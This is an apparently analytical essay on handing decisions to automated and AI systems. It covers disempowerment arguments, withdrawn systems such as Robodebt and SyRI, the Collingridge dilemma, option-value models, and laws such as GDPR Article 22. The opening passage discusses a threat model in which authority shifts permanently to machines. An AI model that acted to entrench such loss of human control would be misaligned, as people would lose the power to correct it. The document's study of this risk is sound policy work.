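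This is an argument from incentives, and no one has observed its final stage. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate the steps it requires: authority moves to machines, people's influence erodes, the means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, because people who delegate a great deal may still keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On this view, a count of delegated decisions is a poor guide to permanent loss. It would be much more useful to know how many decisions an organisation could take back within a year, and what that would require.

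Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out opposition. In his reading, they describe feedback that makes matters worse and ignore feedback that would slow the decline. The societies they depict slide towards disaster without serious conflict, which he finds implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. People also act on what they expect, as when a rumour of failure can cause a run on a sound bank. A widespread belief that machines are taking over could likewise set off strikes, bans or new political movements long before machines did so.

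This is a good objection to any forecast that simply extends present trends. But it does not establish that the opposition would win, and Jedlička himself counts lock-in among the forces at work. The other side could also reply that resistance has often succeeded because the people resisting were needed, and that a strike by workers who have already been replaced does not stop the work. If that is right, the timing of resistance matters more than its likelihood.

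In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey make a stronger claim about a narrower subject. They argue that AI as currently designed damages civic institutions such as the rule of law, universities and the free press, even when people use it as intended, and they call it "a death sentence" for these institutions. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a field, rather than the courts, colleges and newspapers that work within it.

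They give three reasons. First, when staff hand skilled tasks to a machine that appears reliable, they lose their expertise and spend their time fixing its errors. Second, automating a choice removes the reflection and conflict through which people notice that an institution's rules no longer fit. Third, people who deal with machines deal less with one another, so they lose the common purpose that makes honest disagreement possible. The point about conflict is the most original. Two caseworkers who disagree about a claim may discover that the rule is out of date, but when a program settles the claim, they have nothing to argue about and the rule stays unchanged.

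Jedlička's complaint about treating technology as the main actor in history applies even more strongly here, because Hartzog and Silbey place the cause in the design of the systems. In the nursing-home case, however, several NaviHealth employees blamed the managers' target rather than the algorithm. The colonoscopy studies also do not show that expertise routinely decays. Hartzog and Silbey allow that rules could change the outcome, so their forecast describes what would happen without them. Even so, if delegation reliably left institutions unable to correct themselves, systems that did visible harm should have been very hard to remove.

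### Three systems that governments withdrew

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare overpayments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. Someone who had worked for half the year and honestly claimed benefits for the other half could appear to owe money. Officers had previously checked such mismatches, often by asking employers for pay records. From 2016 the system sent letters automatically, and recipients had to prove that they owed nothing.

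The automated scheme, which a Royal Commission later called "neither fair nor legal", ran for a little over three years but might have ended much sooner. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging lacked a proper legal basis, and in 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that it could not prove a debt. The department carried on without appealing to the tribunal's second tier, which sat in public and published its decisions. By then the government had budgeted for more than a billion Australian dollars in savings from the scheme. The department stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019, days before the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt of one recipient, Deanna Amato, was invalid.

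The department still had the skills to make Robodebt's decisions by hand, so lost skill does not explain why the scheme continued. The arithmetic was simple, the department still employed compliance officers, and they could still check pay records the old way. But they could not match the scheme's volume, which at its height reached about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as the department had previously handled in a year. When people took the decisions back, they made far fewer of them. They also had to undo the old ones, and in 2020 the government promised to refund about 470,000 debts.

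The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined records on work, benefits, taxes and housing to flag addresses where fraud seemed likely. The law authorizing it was in force from 2014 until February 2020. Civil-rights groups and a trade union challenged it in the District Court of The Hague, which held that the law breached the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

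SyRI's work was easy to take back because officials had delegated so little to it. A flag could start an investigation, but inspectors still had to carry it out, and officials had used the system in only a handful of neighbourhood projects. The newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2019 that SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud. Few people therefore depended on it, but there was still demand for such a tool. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a wider law on sharing data between agencies, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

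England dropped its algorithm for setting exam grades four days after A-level students received their results. The pandemic had closed schools in 2020, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. A statistical model then set the grades, relying heavily on the school's past results. When A-level students, who are mostly 18, received their grades on 13 August, almost 40% of the grades were lower than their teachers had predicted. A strong student could lose a university place because earlier pupils at her school had done badly. In small classes, grades depended more on teachers' predictions, and this tended to favour private schools. After protests and threats of legal action, the government and Ofqual announced on 17 August that students would receive their teachers' grade wherever it was higher.

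They could reverse the decision so quickly because Ofqual had already collected teachers' grades as an input to the model, and these could fully replace the model's results. But with teachers' grades, the share of A-levels graded A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and universities had to find room for students they had turned away. Ordinary exams returned in 2022, so the capacity to set and mark them had survived two missed summers.

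All three cases count against the idea that institutions lose the power to correct themselves as soon as they delegate. Courts, teachers, lawyers and journalists corrected the mistakes, much as Jedlička would expect. But governments did withdraw these systems, so the cases cannot show how often withdrawal fails, and Horizon shows that it can. These systems were also easier to withdraw than a later one might be. None had run long enough for a generation of staff to train alongside it, and people still knew how to do the work. People harmed by Robodebt and the exam model could also check their letters and results slips against their own pay records or their teachers' predictions, while a hospital patient whose doctor misses an adenoma gets no letter to check.

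## When to make the rules

Students in England discovered the exam model's faults on the day they got their results, when the government could still use teachers' grades instead. Lawmakers rarely learn of a system's faults that quickly while they still have an alternative to it.

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem became known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can control it but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent", he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". More research helps with the early lack of information, but a regulator who fully understands a system may still be unable to remove it.

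The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, risks tend to be harder to manage when they depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, or when the technology is a diffuse, loosely defined capability. Delegated decisions often have both features. The harm a risk score does depends on whether its readers defer to it, and the same language model may draft letters in one office and settle claims in another.

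### Choices that are cheap to correct

Collingridge assumed that people would keep making mistakes about technology, so he advised them to prefer choices they could correct quickly and cheaply. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, explains how he developed this advice. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. When nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he favoured the option with lower fixed costs, since abandoning it wastes less money. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, which he studied in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Such projects can save money through their size, but they take a long time to change.

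Suppose a benefits ministry must choose between one national system on a ten-year contract and separate regional tools on yearly contracts. The regional tools would probably cost more per claim. But a region could drop a bad tool within a year, and officials might notice errors by comparing regions. On Collingridge's view, the ministry would be paying extra for the ability to correct a mistake.

He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners expected demand to grow, so they built large power stations to be safe. Consumers then used the extra electricity, which seemed to confirm the forecast. Similarly, a benefits ministry might automate its rulings to cope with a growing caseload, then reassess everyone twice as often because each ruling costs so little. The larger caseload would then seem to prove that the ministry needed the machine.

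The advice is weaker on who decides what counts as a mistake. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge did not explain how to identify the people a technology affects, or how to give them influence over more powerful groups. He wanted interest groups to share power, each with a veto. But a supplier or a satisfied manager with a veto can also block a correction.

### What it is worth to wait

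Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and economists have a way to calculate it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year developed the idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it with two periods. Analysts, including Fisher, used to replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and pick the option with the larger total. This method ignores the fact that someone who waits can choose after learning more.

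Let *D* be the second-period benefit of developing the land and *P* the benefit of preserving it. Someone who learns both values before choosing can expect E[max(*D*, *P*)], the average of whichever turns out larger. Without that knowledge, they can expect only max(E[*D*], E[*P*]), the larger of the two averages. The option value is the first amount minus the second. It is never negative, because a person can always ignore what they learn.

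Now suppose an insurer can delegate all its claims to a system that has a 60% chance of being sound. Delegating earns the insurer 10 in the first period whether or not the system is sound, because a flaw takes time to do harm. In the second period, it earns another 10 if the system is sound and loses 30 if it is not. Not delegating earns it nothing, and the example ignores interest.

| What the insurer does first | First period | Second period, sound (0.6) | Second period, unsound (0.4) | Expected total |
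|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates everything, with no way back | 10 | 10 | −30 | 10 + 6 − 12 = 4 |
| Delegates everything, and can undo it | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 + 6 = 16 |
| Waits, and the truth emerges anyway | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Waits, but only use reveals the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries a tenth of cases, which reveals the truth but is permanent | 1 | 10 | −3 | 1 + 6 − 1.2 = 5.8 |

If the insurer waits and learns nothing, delegating in the second period is worth 6 − 12 = −6, so it never delegates. If it learns the truth about the system first, it delegates only when the system is sound, which is worth 6. Learning therefore adds an option value of 6 to waiting. An insurer that ignored learning would compare 4 with 0 and delegate immediately. Waiting gives up that 4 but gains 6, leaving the insurer 2 better off.

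The result depends mostly on whether the insurer can take the decisions back and how it learns the truth. If it can take them back before the second period, it has no reason to wait, because immediate delegation earns 16. If it can't, and it can learn the truth only through use, waiting is worthless and the trial is best. Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) noted that some conclusions about option value change when people can take a partial step.

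The trial's value is one-tenth that of immediate, permanent delegation plus nine-tenths that of an informed wait, or 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 6. So if the insurer would learn whether the system is sound anyway, a trial can't beat the better of those two options. A trial becomes useful when the insurer has no other way to learn. Permanent delegation would beat even an informed wait if the system were more than two-thirds likely to be sound, or if the possible loss were below 25 instead of 30.

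The trial also does well because its result is certain, but a real trial might miss the flaw. Expanding after a clean result is justified only if the trial has at least an even chance of catching an unsound system. The trial beats immediate delegation only if that chance is more than five in six.

### Slow adoption across an economy

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry in their model uses an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses. They call this a disaster, and it could range from mass unemployment to disinformation that damages democracy. If a disaster happens, some industries that have switched cannot switch back. The more capable the technology has become, the more harm it does. Each year without a disaster makes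 one seem less likely.

An industry should switch when this year's gain exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck. In their numerical example, with simplified notation, the condition is:

*N* − *O* > *ps* × [*O*/(*r* − *g*) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *h*)]

Here *N* and *O* are the yearly outputs of the new and old technologies, and *h* and *g* are their growth rates. The chance of a disaster this year is *p*, the chance of getting stuck is *s*, the discount rate is *r*, and *d* is the harm as a multiple of the new technology's output. The bracket is the sum, over all future years, of the old output that a stuck industry can never return to and the harm beyond what the new technology produces.

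Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen and an average wait of 20 years if it does, so *p* is 1% at first. They assume that half the industries get stuck, the discount rate is 4%, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. In the least dangerous industry, where harm equals output, the second term in the bracket disappears and the first is 50 years of old output. Half of 1% of that is a quarter of a year's output, so the new technology would have to be more than 25% better for the industry to switch immediately. But the two technologies start out equally good in the example, so even this industry should wait.

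Faster growth in the new technology means that adoption should start sooner but finish later. The formula implies that the first industry should switch after about 18 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and after about 9 if it grows by 3.8%. All industries should have switched after about 40 years at the slower rate and almost 60 at the faster one. Full adoption should take longer because raising growth from 2.6% to 3.8% shrinks *r* − *h* from 1.4% to 0.2%, which makes the discounted future harm seven times as large. The benefits also last and grow, so a few years' delay loses little by comparison.

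These figures illustrate how the model works and are not a timetable, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution. Some of the delay arises because the model starts with two equally good technologies. If harms are smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead. The same could happen if regulators found ways to prevent misuse.

The finding about companies is easier to apply. Companies that bear only part of the harm adopt the technology too early, and industries may adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform might profit from disinformation that damages everyone else. A uniform tax on using the technology slows adoption in every industry but doesn't change the order. Industry-specific taxes can change it, if the government knows enough to set them. The government can also bar the most dangerous uses until a set date and leave the rest alone.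 By analogy, an insurance regulator might let insurers automate approvals now but make them wait to automate refusals, since a wrong refusal can leave a patient without care.

### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about disasters at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects that many harms appear only when a technology is in use. Laboratory tests can find a drug's side effects, but they may not show how a new social media algorithm changes behaviour once millions of people use it.

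In Gans's two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. If adoption is reversible, a regulator may want to speed it up, even at an expected loss at first, to find out sooner whether the technology is harmful. If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning leads an optimist who would have adopted the technology fully to hold some back, and may lead a pessimist who would not have adopted it at all to try a little.

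Gans's assumption makes small trials much less valuable. If a trial on a tenth of the insurer's claims had only a one-in-ten chance of revealing the flaw, a clean result would not justify going further, and the trial's value would fall from 5.8 to 0.4. Small trials are worthwhile only where a few cases can reveal a lot. A few cases could plausibly reveal that a tool misreads a common type of medical note, but they are much less likely to reveal that a profession is losing its skills.

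People also learn little from using a system unless someone measures the results. The colonoscopy researchers could study the loss of attention only because the Polish centres recorded examinations with and without the software. An insurer that delegates every claim and never checks a sample by hand could go ten years without learning its error rate. Neither Gans nor Acemoglu and Lensman account for the cost of such checks, though it may determine how much anyone learns about delegated decisions.

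### The case for waiting to regulate

So far, waiting has meant delaying the technology, but in political debate it usually means delaying the rule, which lets adoption go ahead. Option value can support either kind of delay. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that policy costs can be irreversible too. A law may lead companies to invest in equipment and staff training that have no other use.

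People who favor waiting point first to the benefits that early rules give up. If a regulator had made the insurer in the table wait when the insurer could have reversed its decision, the expected gain would have fallen from 16 to at most 6. The people who lose from such delays are hard to identify. No one in Flint could know which bad pipes the abandoned tool would have found. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) give the example of nuclear power, where they think regulation probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by leaving countries with dirtier air. That estimate depends on how many reactors companies would otherwise have built. Even the prospect of a rule can discourage work. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that manufacturers' liability would be extended.

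Early rules may also regulate the wrong thing. Winter and Bullock give the example of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping and became mostly obsolete as personal computers spread. A law requiring a person to sign each machine decision might suit a system that processes one loan application at a time, but it would fit badly with an AI agent that takes hundreds of small steps to complete one task. Rules are also hard to change once companies and officials have organised their work around them.

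Finally, early rules can protect companies that already dominate a market. If every supplier must pay £500,000 a year for an audit, the cost is 5p per decision for a company that handles ten million and £50 for one that handles ten thousand. Large companies can also afford to help write the standards, and may write them to fit their own products. If this keeps out a newcomer whose system would have been easier to correct, the rule removes the kind of alternative Collingridge wanted to preserve. Exempting small companies helps, but a small supplier's tool can still seriously harm the people it is used to judge.

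These are good reasons to avoid detailed rules about techniques that may soon change, but weaker reasons to do nothing, which Winter and Bullock do not recommend. For the most advanced AI models, they want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend generously on preparing for it. They favour reporting duties, audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expert staff, because building a competent regulator takes years.

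Their plan deals well with the lack of information, but a well-informed regulator may still be unable to act. If insurers have let their reviewing doctors go, even an expert regulator with complete records can't order those doctors to resume work next month. Preparing to regulate delegated decisions therefore also has to include keeping people who can do the work.

### Rules designed to change

Staged adoption lets an organisation delegate a little at first and more as evidence accumulates. It can start with a few cases, with low-stakes cases, or with a person approving each result. California licenses driverless cars this way, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public use. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits later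 that month but let it continue testing with safety drivers. Because the earlier stage still existed, the state could return Cruise to it without banning the technology. Staged adoption does not work well if the company controls the evidence, and the state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting how safe its cars were.

A trial can also miss rare harms. If a flaw causes a serious error in one case in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 cases has less than a 10% chance of including one. The organisation would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance, and someone would still have to recognise the error. Harms that build up over years, such as the loss of skill, may not appear at any early stage.

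Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. One way to run them is a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator usually lets selected companies test a product on a limited number of customers, often with some rules relaxed. The regulator can then learn about the product before writing permanent rules. But companies may behave unusually well while they are being watched, and a small test cannot show what happens when every competitor adopts the same tool. Regulators may also start to judge a sandbox by how many products it launches. In 2017 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reported that around 90% of the firms that had completed testing in its first group were moving towards a wider launch. That figure measures commercial progress, and it would be the same if the tests had missed a slow-acting harm.

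Lawmakers can also write a rule now and have it take effect only when a measurement crosses a threshold. For example, an insurer might be free to automate refusals until independent doctors, checking a random sample, find more than 3% of them wrong. The sample has to be random, rather than drawn from appeals, because few patients appeal, according to the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case. The threshold also has to allow for delay. Suppose a rule is triggered when automation is used in 10% of cases, but takes a year to apply. If use doubles every six months, it will have reached 40% of cases by the time the rule applies.

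Thresholds can become outdated too. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed by the governor in 2024, would have applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock report that within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1, its state-of-the-art system. They suggest letting an agency update such thresholds, though they accept that agencies answer less directly to voters. Whoever sets a threshold also needs critics. Genus and Stirling recall that findings by Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

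An expiry date forces a fresh decision even when nobody has measured anything. Whoever wants the rule to continue has to argue for it again, which means the insurer if its permission to automate refusals ends after three years, or the ban's supporters if a ban on automating them ends. Lawmakers often renew without much scrutiny. The US Congress attached expiry dates to many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made most of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending others until 2020. The expiry date on a permission also loses its force if the insurer has dismissed its doctors by then, because a regulator who refused to renew the permission would leave patients waiting for decisions.

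For that reason, most of these rules work better alongside a duty to keep a human fallback, meaning people who can take over if the machine has to stop. In the insurer's example, being able to take back every case raises the value of full delegation from 4 to 16. The insurer could spend up to 10 on the fallback and still do at least as well as by waiting. If the fallback could take back only half the cases, half the possible loss would remain, and delegation would be worth 10 before the cost of the fallback.

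Companies will be tempted to cut their human fallback, so regulators could order unannounced drills in which staff work without the machine for a few days, though claimants might then wait longer. A duty to "maintain human capacity" also needs to specify a number, because an insurer could otherwise keep two doctors for a million claims. Robodebt's officers still had the skill to do the work but not the capacity.

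## Laws against decisions made by machine alone

Since 2018, people in the European Union have had a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by a machine alone. Britain kept that right when it left the EU and has since rewritten it, and California, Colorado and Italy have adopted rules of their own. Each law sets a test for whether a decision counts as the machine's, and either forbids such decisions, with exceptions, or permits them on conditions. The person affected usually also has rights to notice, an explanation and review by a human.

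The trigger matters most because a decision that doesn't meet it usually carries none of these rights. An invented example helps compare the triggers. Dana packs boxes in a warehouse where software scores workers on scanning speed and idle time. When her scanner breaks, the software counts the eleven hours she waits for a replacement as idle time and flags her for dismissal. Her manager, who has the power to refuse, sees her score and a one-line reason and clicks "approve" after two minutes. He doesn't check the repair log or talk to her.

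### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing ..." if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting how well they will work or whether they will repay a loan. Dana's dismissal has a legal effect because it ends her contract. The regulation's preamble lists the refusal of an online credit application among its examples of decisions with serious enough effects. A film recommendation would normally be far too minor to qualify.

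In joint guidelines in 2018, European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would exclude from Article 22 any decision that a person had touched, including Dana's dismissal. They said a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies a machine's output without any real influence on the result, the authorities still treat the decision as solely automated. Dana's manager looked at almost none of the relevant data, so on this reading his click does not take her dismissal outside Article 22. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and the regulation does not specify how much a person must do.

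An organisation may still leave a decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Dana's employer would struggle to use any of these exceptions. The authorities doubt that workers can freely refuse consent to an employer. They accept that automation is necessary for a contract only if no less intrusive method would work, which might be true when a company receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. In Dana's case, a manager could easily have made the decision. The exception for decisions authorised by law mostly helps governments. German tax offices, for example, may issue some assessments entirely by computer.

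An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health records, which a machine may use for these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Other articles require organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Breaches can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

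### Scores that someone else relies on

A German lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision about her, because the lender chose whether to lend.

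The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The EU court was worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would have the information the borrower needed but no duty to give it to her, and the bank generally would not have it.

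The ruling applies the law according to who or what effectively makes the decision. If the person who signs off adds little, the prediction counts as the decision, even though another organisation made it earlier. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't know about it or object.

The court did not put a figure on "strongly", and agreement rates are hard to interpret. If Dana's managers approve 98% of the software's flags, they may be deferring to it, or 98% of the flags may be right. A regulator would learn more by counting how many of the flags that later proved wrong the managers had stopped. The ruling's reach is also somewhat uncertain. If Dana's employer buys its scores from a supplier, the supplier may be making an automated decision under SCHUFA, but if the employer runs the software itself, no third party is involved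 and a court would have to extend the reasoning to cover it.

### What an explanation must contain

A second credit case settled much of what "meaningful information" requires. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit too weak. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 (case C-203/22) that such a customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result.

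Giving the customer a complex formula is not enough, because few people could understand it. Describing every step is not enough either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Dana, for example, could be told that the software counted eleven idle hours and would not have flagged her for three. She would recognise the broken scanner as the cause at once. Like Tammy Dobbs, whose care an algorithm wrongly cut, she mainly needs to know what data went into the result.

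Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy. The court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A national law cannot rule out disclosure in every case that involves a trade secret.

This right to an explanation is certain only where Article 22 applies. If Dana's manager counts as the decision-maker, her employer can argue that it does not have to explain the software's logic to her. She could still ask for a copy of her personal data, which might include the eleven hours, but she would have to guess how the software used them.

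### The fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. The case began in 2020, when the French human-rights group La Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, summarises the reasoning. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, and blocked others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The decisions affected drivers significantly, because a blocked driver can't take rides or earn money.

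The authority also found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about the automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and will appeal. A spokesperson quoted in Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* said that the company's policies include human review. In The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, Uber adds that 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total.

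The authority found that no person had reviewed the decisions. That made this an easy case under Article 22, because there was no need to judge whether a review was good enough. Uber now says it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. The fine gives other companies a strong reason to involve a person in such decisions, but the case gives them little guidance on what that person must do.

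In an earlier Dutch case, several drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud argued that software had made the decision. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed each case, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that its reviewers were qualified to assess the cases or had done much work on them, and it regarded their role as little more than symbolic. Dana could rely on that reasoning, but she would have to sue first, and the two Dutch courts disagreed about the same reviewers.

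### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify the EU's digital laws. The amendment would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may make them. Since the Court of Justice already treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, this rewording might change little by itself.

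The change to the contract exception is more important. Under the Commission's text, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. A bank would no longer have to worry that its instant online loan refusals were unlawful because it employed loan officers who could have made those decisions. Dana's employer would still have to show that dismissing her was necessary for the contract, but the fact that a manager could have decided would no longer count against it. Dana would keep her right to human intervention, so the change would in effect let an employer move the human decision from before the dismissal to after it.

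EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to "a formal rather than meaningful safeguard". The risk is greatest in employment, because someone who contests a dismissal has already lost their wages, whereas a refused borrower can often apply to another bank while the first one reconsiders.

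National governments seem unwilling to make the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where those governments negotiate, appeared to drop the amendments to Article 22's structure. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary of that position, covers pseudonymised data, excessive requests for information and the reporting of data breaches, but mentions no amendment to Article 22. The Council therefore probably left Article 22 unchanged, although a short summary could omit a small amendment.

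The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, which should settle its position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a report by the German news site Netzpolitik. Lewis Silkin says the target for finishing all the simplification packages is the end of 2027. Until then, the current Article 22 applies.

### Britain writes the test into statute

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 in February 2026. It defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. Parliament turned the European authorities' reading of "solely" into law. The involvement of Dana's manager would probably not count as meaningful.

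But Parliament also relaxed the rules for most personal data. An organisation may now use such data to make solely automated decisions as long as it tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data. Dana's dismissal would therefore be lawful under this Act if her employer provided those safeguards, though she might have a separate claim under employment law. If the software had used her medical records, the employer would need her explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest.

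The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. A government could use this power to require more of reviewers as evidence about them accumulates, or to declare that a light check is enough.

### Two Californian rules for one dismissal

Many Californian employers will have to follow two sets of rules. One is the state's privacy regulations, which cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in matters such as lending, housing, health care and employment. Businesses already using automated tools must comply from January 2027. A tool substantially replaces a person if the business uses its output without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the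 decision.

Dana's manager has the authority and may well understand the score, but he fails because he analysed nothing else. Her employer would therefore have had to notify her before using the software, and would have to explain on request how it reached the result. The employer would also have to let her opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who could overturn it.

SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers only discipline and dismissal and takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that "primarily relies" on one must have a person corroborate the output, using the data behind it or other evidence such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. The employer may not use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or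 finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

The corroboration requirement suits Dana's case well. Her manager might persuade a court that he had not relied solely on the software, perhaps because he knew she had been slow before, but he would still have to show that someone had checked the flag against evidence. Her employer would also have to notify her in writing that it had relied primarily on the system and that a person had corroborated the output, which it could not truthfully do after a two-minute approval.

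SB 947 does not define "primarily relies", so employers can argue about what it means, but they bear the burden of proof once someone shows that they used an automated system to make the decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it met the review and notice requirements. This matters because the employer holds the logs, and Dana cannot know how long her manager spent on her case.

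The penalties are much lower than in Europe. The state can impose $500 per violation, and SB 947 gives workers no new right to sue on their own behalf. If a proper half-hour review cost an employer $25 and the $500 penalty were its only concern, skipping reviews would save money whenever the chance of a penalty was below 5%. But public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, and workers may try to sue under a state law that lets employees enforce the labour code. A union contract can waive the requirements if it does so explicitly, covers pay and working conditions, and protects workers against algorithmic discrimination.

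### Colorado covers influence, Italy voids the dismissal

Colorado's SB 26-189, enacted in May 2026 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, applies when an automated system "materially influenced" an important decision about matters such as work, housing, credit or health care. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take the decision outside the law, because a manager who reads the whole file may still be influenced by the system's score.

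The consequences are milder than a ban. According to the law firm Duane Morris, someone who suffers an adverse outcome can ask to correct wrong data and to have the decision reconsidered "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence rather than default to the system's output. Dana could send in the repair log and expect the reviewer to consider it.

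Rules that the state's Department of Law proposed in August 2026 would go further. Where feasible, the reviewer would be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The reviewer could not use automated decision-making technology in the review, so a second program could not assess Dana's file. Employers would have 45 days to finish the review and, where possible, would have to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime. An employer that called a review commercially unreasonable would have to prove that it was, and the factors considered would include the harm, the cost and the employer's size. These details could change before the rules become final.

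Italy takes nearly the opposite approach, with a narrow rule and severe consequences for breaking it. Legislative Decree 179 of 2026 took effect on 23 October. According to Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026), Article 41 bars employers from basing final decisions on hiring, dismissal, discipline or performance solely on automated processing. These decisions require "effective and independent human decision-making", a requirement workers cannot waive. A dismissal that breaches the rule is void. In Italian law that generally means reinstatement and back pay, so Dana would get her job back as well as a right to complain.

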